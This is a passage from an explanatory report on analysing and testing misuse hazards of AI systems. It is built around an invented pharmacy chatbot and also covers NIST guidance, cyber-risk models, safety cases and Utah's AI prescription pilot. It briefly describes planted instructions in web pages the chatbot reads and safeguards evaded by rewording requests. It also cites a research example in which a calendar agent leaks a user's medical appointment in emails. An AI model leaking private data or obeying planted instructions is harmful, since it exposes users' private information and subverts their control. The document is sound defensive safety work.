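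The draft doesn't appear to have become final. Comments closed in March 2025, and a publications list from NIST (2026), dated 2 March, still includes the second version among current drafts. The list is weak evidence, since it also includes the 2024 version that the second version replaced. NIST is still working on related questions, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "uplift" means the extra ability that people get from an AI system.

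#### Harms outside the first draft

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society, two American non-profit organizations, objected that the first NIST draft explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (false statements that a model makes up). They argued that people can misuse a model to discriminate or to spread convincing falsehoods. They also argued that the harms the draft did cover affect some groups more than others. Sexual images made without consent, for example, disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people, and a safeguard designed without considering this could fail the people who most need it.

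NIST's second draft covers only deliberate misuse and refers developers to its other guidance for the remaining risks. That is reasonable, since a guide to deliberate misuse can't cover every fault in a model, but CDT and Data & Society make a good point that an average severity rating can hide a group that suffers much more than everyone else. The pharmacy chain should rate severity separately for customers over 80 if false calls from "the pharmacy" mostly deceive them, because they may then stop trusting the real pharmacy and go without their tablets.

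### Quantitative models of cyber misuse

The most detailed attempts to put numbers on misuse concern cyberattacks, where there is at least some historical data. Murray and colleagues, many of them at the research organization SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

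They worked in six steps:

1. They chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. They divided each attack into stages, using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. The attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the one before.
3. They estimated a baseline for attackers who get no real help from AI, using past incidents, published statistics and expert review.
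4. They chose two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what an AI system can do.
5. They asked experts how each number in the model would change if attackers had an AI system that could do a given task.
6. They combined the answers by simulation, drawing values at random from each expert's range many times over, which gives a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

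The fifth step is the weakest because nobody has data linking a score on a hacking test to the number of companies criminals will attack. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range, then revised their answers after a group discussion. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required 50 such estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

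With the best AI available in October 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still for an imagined system that could do every task in the two tests. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others from attacks that were more likely to succeed or more damaging. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the results for the imagined system may now be more relevant.

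Some of the results should be read with caution. Simple phishing had the largest increase with the AI of the time, yet neither test measures skill at deceiving people. Expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average when a few very large losses account for much of it, so part of the fall is probably an artefact.

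Human and simulated experts both assessed the small-business scenario, and their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans', and the humans' estimates of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, those results are too low. But the models also assume that attackers can bypass all of an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve, which pushes the estimates up. It's hard to say which error is larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

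*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar multiplication to divide an assumed $500 billion of yearly cybercrime into ten pathways. For phishing and account theft, it multiplies 80 million attempts by a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success to get $80 billion. These inputs are the authors' assumptions, meant to illustrate the method, and the paper says that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent validation.

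These models also have to account for dependence between the stages of an attack. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has two stages and AI gives an attacker a 10% chance of completing each. The attacker succeeds 1% of the time if the stages are independent, but 10% of the time if both depend on the same skill, so that anyone who can do one can do the other. Modelling every such connection quickly becomes impractical as factors are added, because five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45.

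### Numerical estimates or thresholds

Many AI developers set *capability thresholds* instead of estimating risk in this way. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going ahead. Murray and colleagues object that this leaves the risk unmeasured, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. They add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult with a word like "significant".

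Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI took a different view in their comments on the first NIST draft. They accepted that thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm are more principled than capability thresholds, but considered the risk estimates too unreliable to determine whether a developer releases a model. Developers can test capabilities more reliably, so the researchers recommended using risk estimates mainly to set capability thresholds, and otherwise as one input among several.

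Both sides are right about the other's weakness. A capability test can precisely measure something only loosely connected to harm, while a risk assessment estimates harm directly but may be wrong by a factor of ten. The two approaches are also closer than they seem, since some capability thresholds already contain numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives several examples, including the AI company Magic's threshold of a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack and Meta's reference to weaknesses that would take expert teams a month or more to find. These figures describe how much a model can help an attacker, not the probability of harm.

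How good an estimate has to be depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the SaferAI models, concede that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover a fraction of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound can't show that a product is safe, but it may still show which safeguard to build first, since models with very different estimates of the damage can point to the same measures as the most effective at reducing it.

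The pharmacy chain can follow the same division. It can use rough numbers to choose between a limit on login attempts and a filter on outgoing messages. For a harm that could kill, it should set a firm requirement, such as allowing no refill request that exceeds the current prescription, and keep it even if the harm is estimated to be unlikely. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a separate decision.

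### Reporting what the team doesn't know

A rating should include a range, a unit and a reason. "Between 2 and 400 successful attempts a month, mostly because we don't know how many users are hostile" is more useful to a manager than "medium", and it helps the team decide what to find out next. The team can test each input by varying it across its plausible range while holding the others fixed. In the first calculation, the share of hostile users changes the answer twentyfold and the success rate changes it tenfold. A supervised trial that measured the share of hostile users would therefore narrow the range more than further work on the success rate.

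Tests in which every misuse attempt fails need the same treatment. If 300 attempts to misuse the chatbot all fail, the team should write "no successes in 300 attempts; the true rate could be about 1%" rather than "0%". If the true success rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of 300 failures in a row, so the test can't confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, somebody with 200 independent tries would probably succeed. The team should also record who made the attempts, because 300 tries by the chain's own staff are weak evidence of how a skilled attacker would do.

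Averages are a poor way to report severity when most cases are mild and a few are terrible. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. A *loss exceedance curve* shows this for every size of loss. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes how to build one for cyberattacks by combining the frequency of incidents with a distribution of possible losses, and warns that the usual choice, the log-normal, understates the most extreme losses. Instead of the full curve, the pharmacy could report two or three points on it, such as a 30% chance of at least one hospital admission in a year and a 1% chance of a death.

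Three entries in the chain's register might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Misuse | Likelihood | Severity | Basis | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A thief orders medicines with a stolen password** | 5 to 60 successful orders a year | Usually financial loss; death if someone takes a dangerous quantity | Past account thefts; a guess at how much easier the chatbot makes it | A leak of customers' passwords |
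| **An outsider plants an instruction in a manufacturer's web page** | Less than once in ten years to twice a year | Could affect every customer who asks about that medicine | Competition results; no known case at a pharmacy | A report of such an attack on any retailer |
| **A customer resells his sleeping tablets** | Unknown | Addiction or overdose among buyers | None yet | A search of past refill records |

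When two team members disagree about a rating, the register should keep both ranges and the reasons for them. If a pharmacist expects 50 thefts a year and an engineer expects five, the average of 27.5 matches neither estimate, and the pharmacist may know about a kind of fraud that the engineer has never seen. Each entry also needs a date and the model version it applies to, because a supplier update can suddenly change the success rate.

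Entering "unknown" is acceptable, and better than choosing a 3 because it is the middle of the scale. For the reseller, the chain should set the priority by severity alone until someone searches the refill records.

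## Turning hazards into requirements, tests and a release decision

The pharmacy chain has decided that no refill request may exceed the current prescription, even if harm seems unlikely. This rule will protect people only once someone has built a check to enforce it and shown that the check works.

### From a hazard to a test

The team starts with the first hazard from the STPA analysis. It inverts the hazard into a constraint, then makes the wording specific enough to test.

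| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Hazard (H-1)** | The chain supplies a medicine or strength that the customer's doctor has stopped or replaced |
| **Constraint (C-1)** | The chain supplies only what the doctor currently prescribes |
| **Requirement (R-1)** | The refill tool rejects any request whose medicine, strength or quantity doesn't match an active prescription in the customer's name |
| **Safeguard (S-1)** | A check inside the refill tool, which looks up the prescription record itself and ignores anything the chatbot has written about it |
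| **Test (T-1)** | Testers send the tool 400 requests, half of them wrong in one field; it must reject all 200 wrong ones and accept the rest |

With these entries, the order that caused the warfarin accident would still get through, because nobody had cancelled the old prescription, so the old strength matched an active one. The team would discover this by using the accident as a test case. It would then need another requirement, R-2: when a customer has active prescriptions for two strengths of the same medicine, the tool holds the request until a pharmacist has checked with the doctor. Some patients take two strengths of warfarin together to make up one dose, so the pharmacist also needs a way to record that both are correct.

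R-1 and R-2 only prevent errors, so R-3 addresses the STPA constraint on catching those that get through. When a doctor changes a prescription, the software must hold any uncollected order for the old version and tell a pharmacist to phone anyone who has just collected one. To test this, the team can change 20 dummy prescriptions at different stages after approval and check which of the old orders are still handed out.

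Each entry records the number of the one it came from, so people can follow the links in both directions. They can find hazards that still need a test, as well as tests that don't trace back to any hazard. Those tests may be unnecessary, or they may guard against something the team never wrote down. If the company that maintains the prescription records changes their format, an engineer can start at S-1 and find every test to repeat.

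The wording of a requirement also determines who has to act. The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends rewriting a line in a usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, as something the safeguards must prevent, so that the duty falls on the developer rather than on users. The institute also suggests naming the people the safeguard should stop and any assumptions behind it. R-1, for example, assumes that the prescription record is right, but the record will be wrong if a doctor tells a patient by phone to halve her tablets and forgets to update it.

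### A calendar agent that reveals an appointment

Private information is harder to control than a refill request because it can appear anywhere in a model's output. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues describe an example in which nobody attacks the system. An agent resolves conflicts in its user's calendar, using tools that list events, change them and send emails. The user adds a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which conflicts with a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment.

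Doshi and colleagues start with what the stakeholders value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely news, so another loss is finding out late. The researchers turn these losses into two requirements, then into two specifications that software can check.

| Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|
| Emails about a change give only the essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorizes it | An event's details are private to anyone not attending it, and whatever derives from them is at least as private; no email may contain data private to its recipient |
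| The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change | Directly after each change to an event, the agent sends one email to every attendee |

The agent needs both, since one that never sent email would meet the first requirement and fail the second.

Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply one of four levels of enforcement. It would *block* private data from reaching the email tool and *require* an email to each attendee after a change. It would *allow* the first such email without asking the user whether it was necessary. It would ask the user to *confirm* any email that included private information. At the pharmacy, R-1 is a block and R-2 is a confirmation given by a pharmacist instead of the customer.

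To check the design, the researchers described the agent's steps, tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a language for building logical models of software. Alloy's analyser then tried every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email. With the rules in place, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

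This result is stronger than a thousand clean test runs, but it applies only to the Alloy model. The software that would intercept real tool calls was still future work. The search could also miss a leak that needed more steps than the limit. The rules depend on labels that mark which data is private and which tools can send it outside. If a tool's maker labels a diagnosis as public, the software would let it through without breaking any rule.

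Labels can also be too strict. The agent chose three o'clock because of the noon appointment, so the new time derives from private information. Read literally, the first specification would block the email that the second one requires. The researchers suggest hiding unrelated events from the model while it writes the email, or asking the user, though people who see too many such questions stop reading them.

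Doshi and colleagues restrict the method to narrow agents because precise safety requirements are hard to write for broad ones. The pharmacy's refill tool is narrow enough for the method, but the chatbot's medical answers are not, because no label on a piece of data can mark advice as wrong.

### Choosing safeguards and counting their cost

The chain can act at several points between a person's intention and a harm, and honest customers pay something at each.

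| Safeguard | Example at the pharmacy | Cost to legitimate users | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removing a function** | The chatbot can't request sleeping tablets | Patients who need them have to phone or queue | Nobody using the chatbot, though the reseller can go to the counter |
| **Restricting access** | A login from a new device needs a code sent to the customer's phone | A customer who has lost her phone can't order her heart tablets | A relative who borrows the customer's own device |
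| **Filtering** | Software blocks messages that look like an attempt at fraud | Some harmless requests look the same | Someone who rewords the request |
| **Asking for confirmation** | The app shows the strength and asks the customer to check it | An extra step every time, which people learn to skip | A thief, who simply confirms |
| **Monitoring** | Staff review accounts that always order on the first permitted day | Staff see private medical details and may question innocent people | Anyone who does the harm before the review |

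Even a filter with a low error rate can block many legitimate customers. In the invented figures used for the risk ratings, the chatbot had two million conversations a month, of which 1,000 were hostile. A filter that caught every hostile conversation but wrongly blocked 1% of the others would turn away about 20,000 customers a month, or 20 for each hostile conversation it stopped. A chain that used such a filter would do better to apply it only where the harm could be serious, and to offer a pharmacist's number with every refusal.

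Utah has tried some of these safeguards on real patients. In a state pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a concern that people with substance use disorders could manipulate such a system to get drugs. The pilot covers 190 common medicines and leaves out painkillers, ADHD medicines and injections. This excludes the drugs people would be most tempted to seek, but patients who take ADHD medicines responsibly can't use the service to renew them. Access checks also cost money. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, which it said covered identity checks and retrieving medical records (Medical Economics, 2026).

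Safeguards also become less effective over time, as people learn what the filter misses and staff stop reading alerts. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers to plan for maintenance, as well as for safeguards that limit access and safeguards inside the system. One option is to pay outsiders who report ways around the safeguards. The chain could offer such a reward cheaply, and the first reports might come from its own pharmacists.

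### Deriving tests from a hazard model

R-1 is easy to test because the check is ordinary software, which gives the same result for the same request. A team can test every field and every kind of mismatch. Testing what the chatbot writes, or what people do with it, takes more planning.

Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, show how to plan such tests from a hazard model. They worked at MITRE in support of the US Defense Department's testing office. Their example is a fictional chatbot that answers business analysts' questions by searching a collection of documents and passing the results to a language model. They derived six hazard scenarios from STPA and earlier literature, because teams that started from scratch found the work slow and produced long, repetitive lists. AI specialists rate how likely each scenario is on technical grounds, and users rate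 how badly it would affect their work.

| Hazard scenario | Technical risk | Severity | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Red teaming; published benchmarks for the model |
| A user does something unauthorized | Low | Moderate | Red teaming |
| A harmless question gets unacceptable content | Low | Low | Red teaming for that content; benchmarks |
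| Nobody notices a poor answer | High | High | Trials with users; measures of the answers and of the search; benchmarks |
| A user can't correct a poor answer | Low | High | Trials of overrides and fallbacks |
| A user trusts the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | Trials with users |

The scenario with the highest ratings, a poor answer that the user doesn't notice, needs tests at four levels. The first is a trial with users to see whether they spot mistakes. At the second, testers measure whether the complete chatbot gives correct and relevant answers. At the third, they measure whether the search found the right passages and whether the answer was based only on them, which helps locate the fault. The fourth level is the model on its own, which published benchmarks cover. A company that rents its model may have to rely on the supplier's figures for the fourth level, but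 it can run the other tests itself.

The pharmacy could copy the trial with users by slipping 50 dummy requests for the wrong strength into its pharmacists' queues over several weeks, half on quiet mornings and half on busy afternoons. If the pharmacists caught 24 of the 25 morning requests but only 15 of the afternoon ones, the pharmacy would know it couldn't count their review as a safeguard at the busiest times.

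Charnetzki and Pomales report no test results, and a ready-made set of scenarios can make it easy to overlook hazards it leaves out. For example, an outsider who plants an instruction in one of the documents the system reads isn't a malicious user of the system, so the closest scenario is unacceptable content after a harmless question. They rated that scenario low on both scales, but a chatbot that reads web pages anyone can edit would need a higher rating.

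#### How many clean results are enough

Some requirements concern answers that should almost never occur, such as a schedule for coming off an anti-seizure medicine. If a system gives harmful answers 1% of the time, a team that runs 300 tests still has about a 5% chance of seeing none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the number of tests needed grows in inverse proportion to the harm rate. For the same confidence at a rate of one in 100,000, the team would have to run and grade about 300,000 tests.

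Making tests harder can help more than adding more of them. Suppose a skilled red team would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe chatbot but only 10% of the time against an acceptable one. In Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt by that team is as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a test where the unsafe chatbot would fail 0.1% of the time and the acceptable one 0.05%. A red team that beats acceptable and unsafe chatbots equally often provides no evidence, even if its success rate is high. Developers seldom know these rates and would have to estimate them by trying the red team on chatbots they already understand.

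For harms that could kill, the chain should therefore put the decisive safeguard in exhaustively testable software wherever possible. It can do this for refills, but for the anti-seizure medicine it has only training, filters and a pharmacist's phone number, and it has to acknowledge in the safety case that the evidence is weaker.

### Arguing that the chatbot is safe enough

A safety case connects the test results to the decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of argument about misuse: that the system lacks the ability to do the harm, or that safeguards prevent people from using an ability it has. The pharmacy can use the first argument for medicines that the refill tool can't order, but needs the second for everything else.

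For refills, the chain's argument might rest on four claims:

- The refill tool rejects requests that don't match a current prescription. The evidence is T-1 and the replay of the warfarin accident.
- Pharmacists catch most of the errors that the tool can't detect. The evidence is the trial with dummy requests.
- If a safeguard fails, the chain will notice and can switch off the refill tool within an hour. The evidence is a timed drill.
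- The safeguards will stay in place. The evidence is a rule that no one can change the tool's permissions alone.

The fourth claim is easy to forget, since every test describes the system on the day of the test.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much more detailed safety argument for an AI assistant that could help a novice cause a large-scale disaster. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer then adds the time testers would have lost to account bans, which a separate team measures, and estimates how much the total delay would reduce the number of successful attempts to cause a disaster.

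With invented numbers, suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the project takes 30 days with an unprotected model. If getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the attacker has to spend 50 days for the same chance of success. The safeguards reduce risk because some attackers give up before then. Written out, the yearly risk is:

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success, given how long attackers persist

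The developer calculates this with the protected assistant available and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. The developer releases the assistant only if that risk is below a threshold set in advance, keeps testing after release, and corrects any problem within a month, before the risk passes the threshold. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, then simulated what would happen if a method that defeated every safeguard suddenly appeared. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, so a correction within a month would come soon enough.

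The pharmacy can't rely on that month, because a wrong refill takes one request and can injure someone within days. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of which come from expert judgement. Its main use may be to help people find exactly which input they disagree about.

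Even the largest developers are still learning to write safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an aspiration and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

The pharmacy still has some risks after all this work. A doctor may forget to update a record, and the reseller can keep ordering on the first permitted day. Somebody has to decide whether the benefits justify these risks and sign a document that lists the risks. That person needs the authority to delay the release and shouldn't be the manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. The chief pharmacist is a good candidate, with the head of security signing separately for the risks from thieves and outsiders.

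Large AI companies also have different people advise and decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The final decision stays inside the company, even though people outside it bear much of the risk.

In Utah, a company can propose safety benchmarks, but the state has to agree to them, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The regulator for the profession signs the agreement alongside the office. At first, a doctor reviews every prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. The AI can send renewals directly only after the company has met the benchmarks and the office has approved the change, so a company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage.

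The early results show why such a stage is useful. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The doctors therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about six or seven of every 100 cases, and without their review those renewals would have gone to a pharmacy. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

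An outside red team also found possible weaknesses when people used the system adversarially, but the state kept the pilot going. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page explains that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the unauthorized supply of controlled drugs. The first reason doesn't address the red team's findings, which weren't about typical users, and the second addresses them only for controlled drugs. Probably the best argument for accepting the risk is that doctors were still authorizing every renewal at that point, but this argument will no longer apply once the AI sends renewals directly.

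Utah's medical licensing board did not accept it. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter of concern in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board demanded an immediate shutdown and warned that automated refills bypass critical clinical safeguards, and some members said the pilot had taken them by surprise (Medical Economics, 2026). The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office. By October, the state's pilots also involved the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The pharmacy chain could avoid a similar dispute by showing its safety case, before anyone signs it, to the pharmacists who will approve the refills.

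### What reopens the analysis

The signed approval covers only the version of the chatbot that the team tested. The chain should agree before release which changes would cancel it, because afterwards there will always be a reason to treat a change as minor.

| Change | What the team repeats |
|---|---|
| **A new tool**, such as the automatic refill | The search for unsafe control actions, and a new column in the misuse grid |
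| **A new user group**, such as carers | The list of actors, and every test of who can see or order what |
| **A new model version** | All tests of the chatbot's answers and of planted instructions; a quick run of T-1 is enough for the refill check, which doesn't rely on the model |
| **An incident or near miss** | The links from the hazard to the test, to find the one that failed |

Utah has already had to revise its conditions. Doctronic could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now needs 250 of its own. Under the original rule, routine renewals of one kind of medicine could have qualified the AI to renew another that it had hardly handled. Utah also removed two medicines, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence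 Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires written approval for changes to the company's plan, lets either side end the pilot at any time, and expires after 12 months. An expiry date is worth copying because it forces a new decision even if nobody has noticed a change.

Near misses are easy to ignore because nobody gets hurt. If a pharmacist rejects a request for the wrong strength of warfarin, the customer is safe, but either R-1 or R-2 has failed or the prescription record was wrong. The chain should promptly find out which, because a busy pharmacist might not catch the next error.

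## Judging whether the analysis is complete

The pharmacy chain's file now holds a grid of misuses, FMEA and HAZOP tables, an STPA, a risk register and a safety case. Somebody who didn't write it has to judge whether the team looked hard enough. The file's length is a poor guide, because a team can lengthen a hazard list by splitting one row into three or by asking a language model for another hundred rows.

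A reviewer can check four properties separately, since a file may have one without the others.

| Property | What the reviewer wants to know | A test at the pharmacy | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | How many of the real hazards are in the file? | Plant ten flaws in a copy of the design documents and count how many the team finds | Planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones |
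| **Validity** | Are the entries true of the chatbot in use? | Compare them with later incidents and near misses | Staff don't report everything |
| **Repeatability** | Would other analysts find the same hazards? | Give a second team the same documents, but not the first team's list | Two similar teams can share a blind spot |
| **Usefulness** | Did the chain do anything differently as a result? | List the changes it made to the design | A new warning counts the same as a new safety check |

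### Coverage

Coverage is hard to measure because nobody knows how many hazards there are. Planting a known number of flaws avoids this problem. A colleague could alter the design documents so that the refill tool no longer checks whose account is logged in, make nine other changes of that sort, and see how many the team notices. With only ten flaws, though, a team that finds seven could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The test can expose a careless analysis, but it can't show that an analysis is complete.

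Researchers can also compare methods by counting what people find with each. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, trained 21 students in fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA. Each of three groups of seven used each method once to list safety requirements for the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system, with two hours per task.

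| | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirements found ("recall")** | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| **Types of requirement found** | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Average time in minutes** | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA scored highest on both measures of effectiveness, but the three recall figures add up to 1. This suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's count by the combined count for all three, without removing duplicates. If so, three methods that all found every requirement would score only 0.33 each, and a group could raise its score by writing one requirement as two. The count of types is harder to inflate, and STPA's lead over FMEA on that measure is small.

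STPA also took the longest, which doesn't fit its developers' claim that it needs much less time than the older methods. The students were beginners, so experienced analysts might get different results, and the averages come from only nine group reports.

Applying a second method to the same system can also reveal gaps. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA to an untrusted AI agent for which other researchers had sketched a safety case, and identifies further causes of harm that the safety case would need to address. In one scenario, the function that resets the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing checks that the reset worked. The original sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison doesn't show that STPA is better than other systematic methods.

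### Whether two teams find the same hazards

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) defines an analysis as repeatable if different analysts get the same results when they apply the same method to the same system. Two hospital teams in the same English NHS trust separately used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

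The overlap allows a rough estimate of what both teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it was equally likely to find any failure, its own 50 should be about 34% of all the failures there are:

50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

The teams listed 83 different failures between them, so about 64 would be missing from both lists. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. Some failures are obvious to everybody, which increases the overlap between the lists and can make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if the teams describe the same failure in different words, because the overlap then looks smaller than it is.

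Differences in wording can make two analyses seem to disagree more than they do. The software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compares hazard analyses written by different language models. An early version reported total disagreement when the models had only used different names for the same controllers. Matching entries by shared words raised the measured agreement, and matching them by meaning raised it by another 43 to 61 percentage points. If the pharmacy chain compares two lists, a person who knows the system should decide which entries are the same.

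Analysts disagree about scores as well. At a British radiotherapy centre, staff individually scored 34 failure modes for severity, occurrence and detectability. According to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, scores for half of the failure modes differed by more than five points on at least one scale. When the staff met to agree on final scores, they also removed two failure modes and added four. The meeting improved the list, but a reviewer who sees only the agreed scores won't know how much the individual scores differed.

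The results of an STPA depend heavily on how the analyst draws the control structure. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) judge that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different structures and identify different hazards, though they did not test this in an experiment. They consider this variation normal for qualitative methods, which they say are designed to make analysts' judgements open to inspection rather than to eliminate them.

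At the pharmacy, one analyst might include the manager who decides how many pharmacists work each shift, and another might leave the manager out. The second analyst could easily miss that nobody tells the manager how long the queue of refill requests has become. Written steps for drawing the structure may reduce such differences. The self-adaptive systems study found that following its steps often meant returning to the source documents to confirm details, but it didn't test the steps with independent analysts.

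### Comparing the file with real incidents

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the two hospital teams' work in several ways. A researcher shadowed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and saw the same main steps that the teams had mapped, so the teams understood the process. But their lists of failures were incomplete, as only 13 of the 22 relevant incidents in the trust's database from three years were of types the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the database.

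Both teams overlooked the possibility that a patient would not get the drug. They might have found it by applying the HAZOP guide word "no" or by looking for missing commands, as in STPA.

Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other professionals to comment on the lists. Only three replied, but one of them pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age, so even one fresh reader can be worth consulting.

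The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected about one a year, and either estimate could be wrong.

Incidents that occur once a chatbot is in use are a biased test of the analysis. If the team found a hazard and the pharmacy chain fixed it, no incident will occur to confirm that the entry was right, so the incidents that do occur will make the analysis look worse than it was. When a pharmacist reports a near miss, the chain should record whether the hazard was missing from the file, listed without a safeguard, or listed with a safeguard that failed, because only a missing hazard means that the analysis had a gap.

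### What an analysis costs and what it changes

People may not have time for even a short analysis. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, introduced FMEA in the children's department of a Finnish hospital. Teams of three to six people spent two to four hours analysing each of eight processes. Staff had proposed 19 topics but dropped seven because the people involved had no time.

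The eight analyses identified 59 failure modes and produced 52 corrective actions. One team decided to replace the glass bottles used in pasteurizing breast milk, hoping this would help with four of the five failures it had found. Other actions were as simple as sharing information, so the total of 52 is a poor measure of how much safer the department became.

Google has used STPA on large software systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas of a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They identified defects, and doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 other major incidents". If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took the equivalent of about five months of one engineer's full-time work.

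By December 2024, Google was reporting that it had found hundreds of scenarios, with "engineer-weeks of work per analysis". One analysis concerned software that cuts a service's share of computing resources when the service seems to need less. Engineers had studied closely how the software calculated a cut, but they understood much less about the usage data it relied on. In 2021, wrong data led the software to schedule a cut to a critical service. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it sent no notification, and the cut caused a significant outage.

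These accounts come from Google, which has invested in the method, and once an incident has happened, it is easier to say that an analysis would have prevented it. Google also reports increasing success at finding problems before they cause outages, but its 2024 account gives no outage rates from before and after it adopted STPA.

None of the studies described here shows that incidents became rarer after a hazard analysis, whether of a chatbot, a hospital process or an industrial plant. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues note that FMEA studies usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report a reduction in failures. Proving that an analysis reduced incidents would be hard, since serious incidents are rare and a company that analyses hazards carefully is probably careful in other ways too. The pharmacy chain could start by measuring something more frequent, such as how often pharmacists reject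 the chatbot's requests before and after each design change.

### What practitioners say

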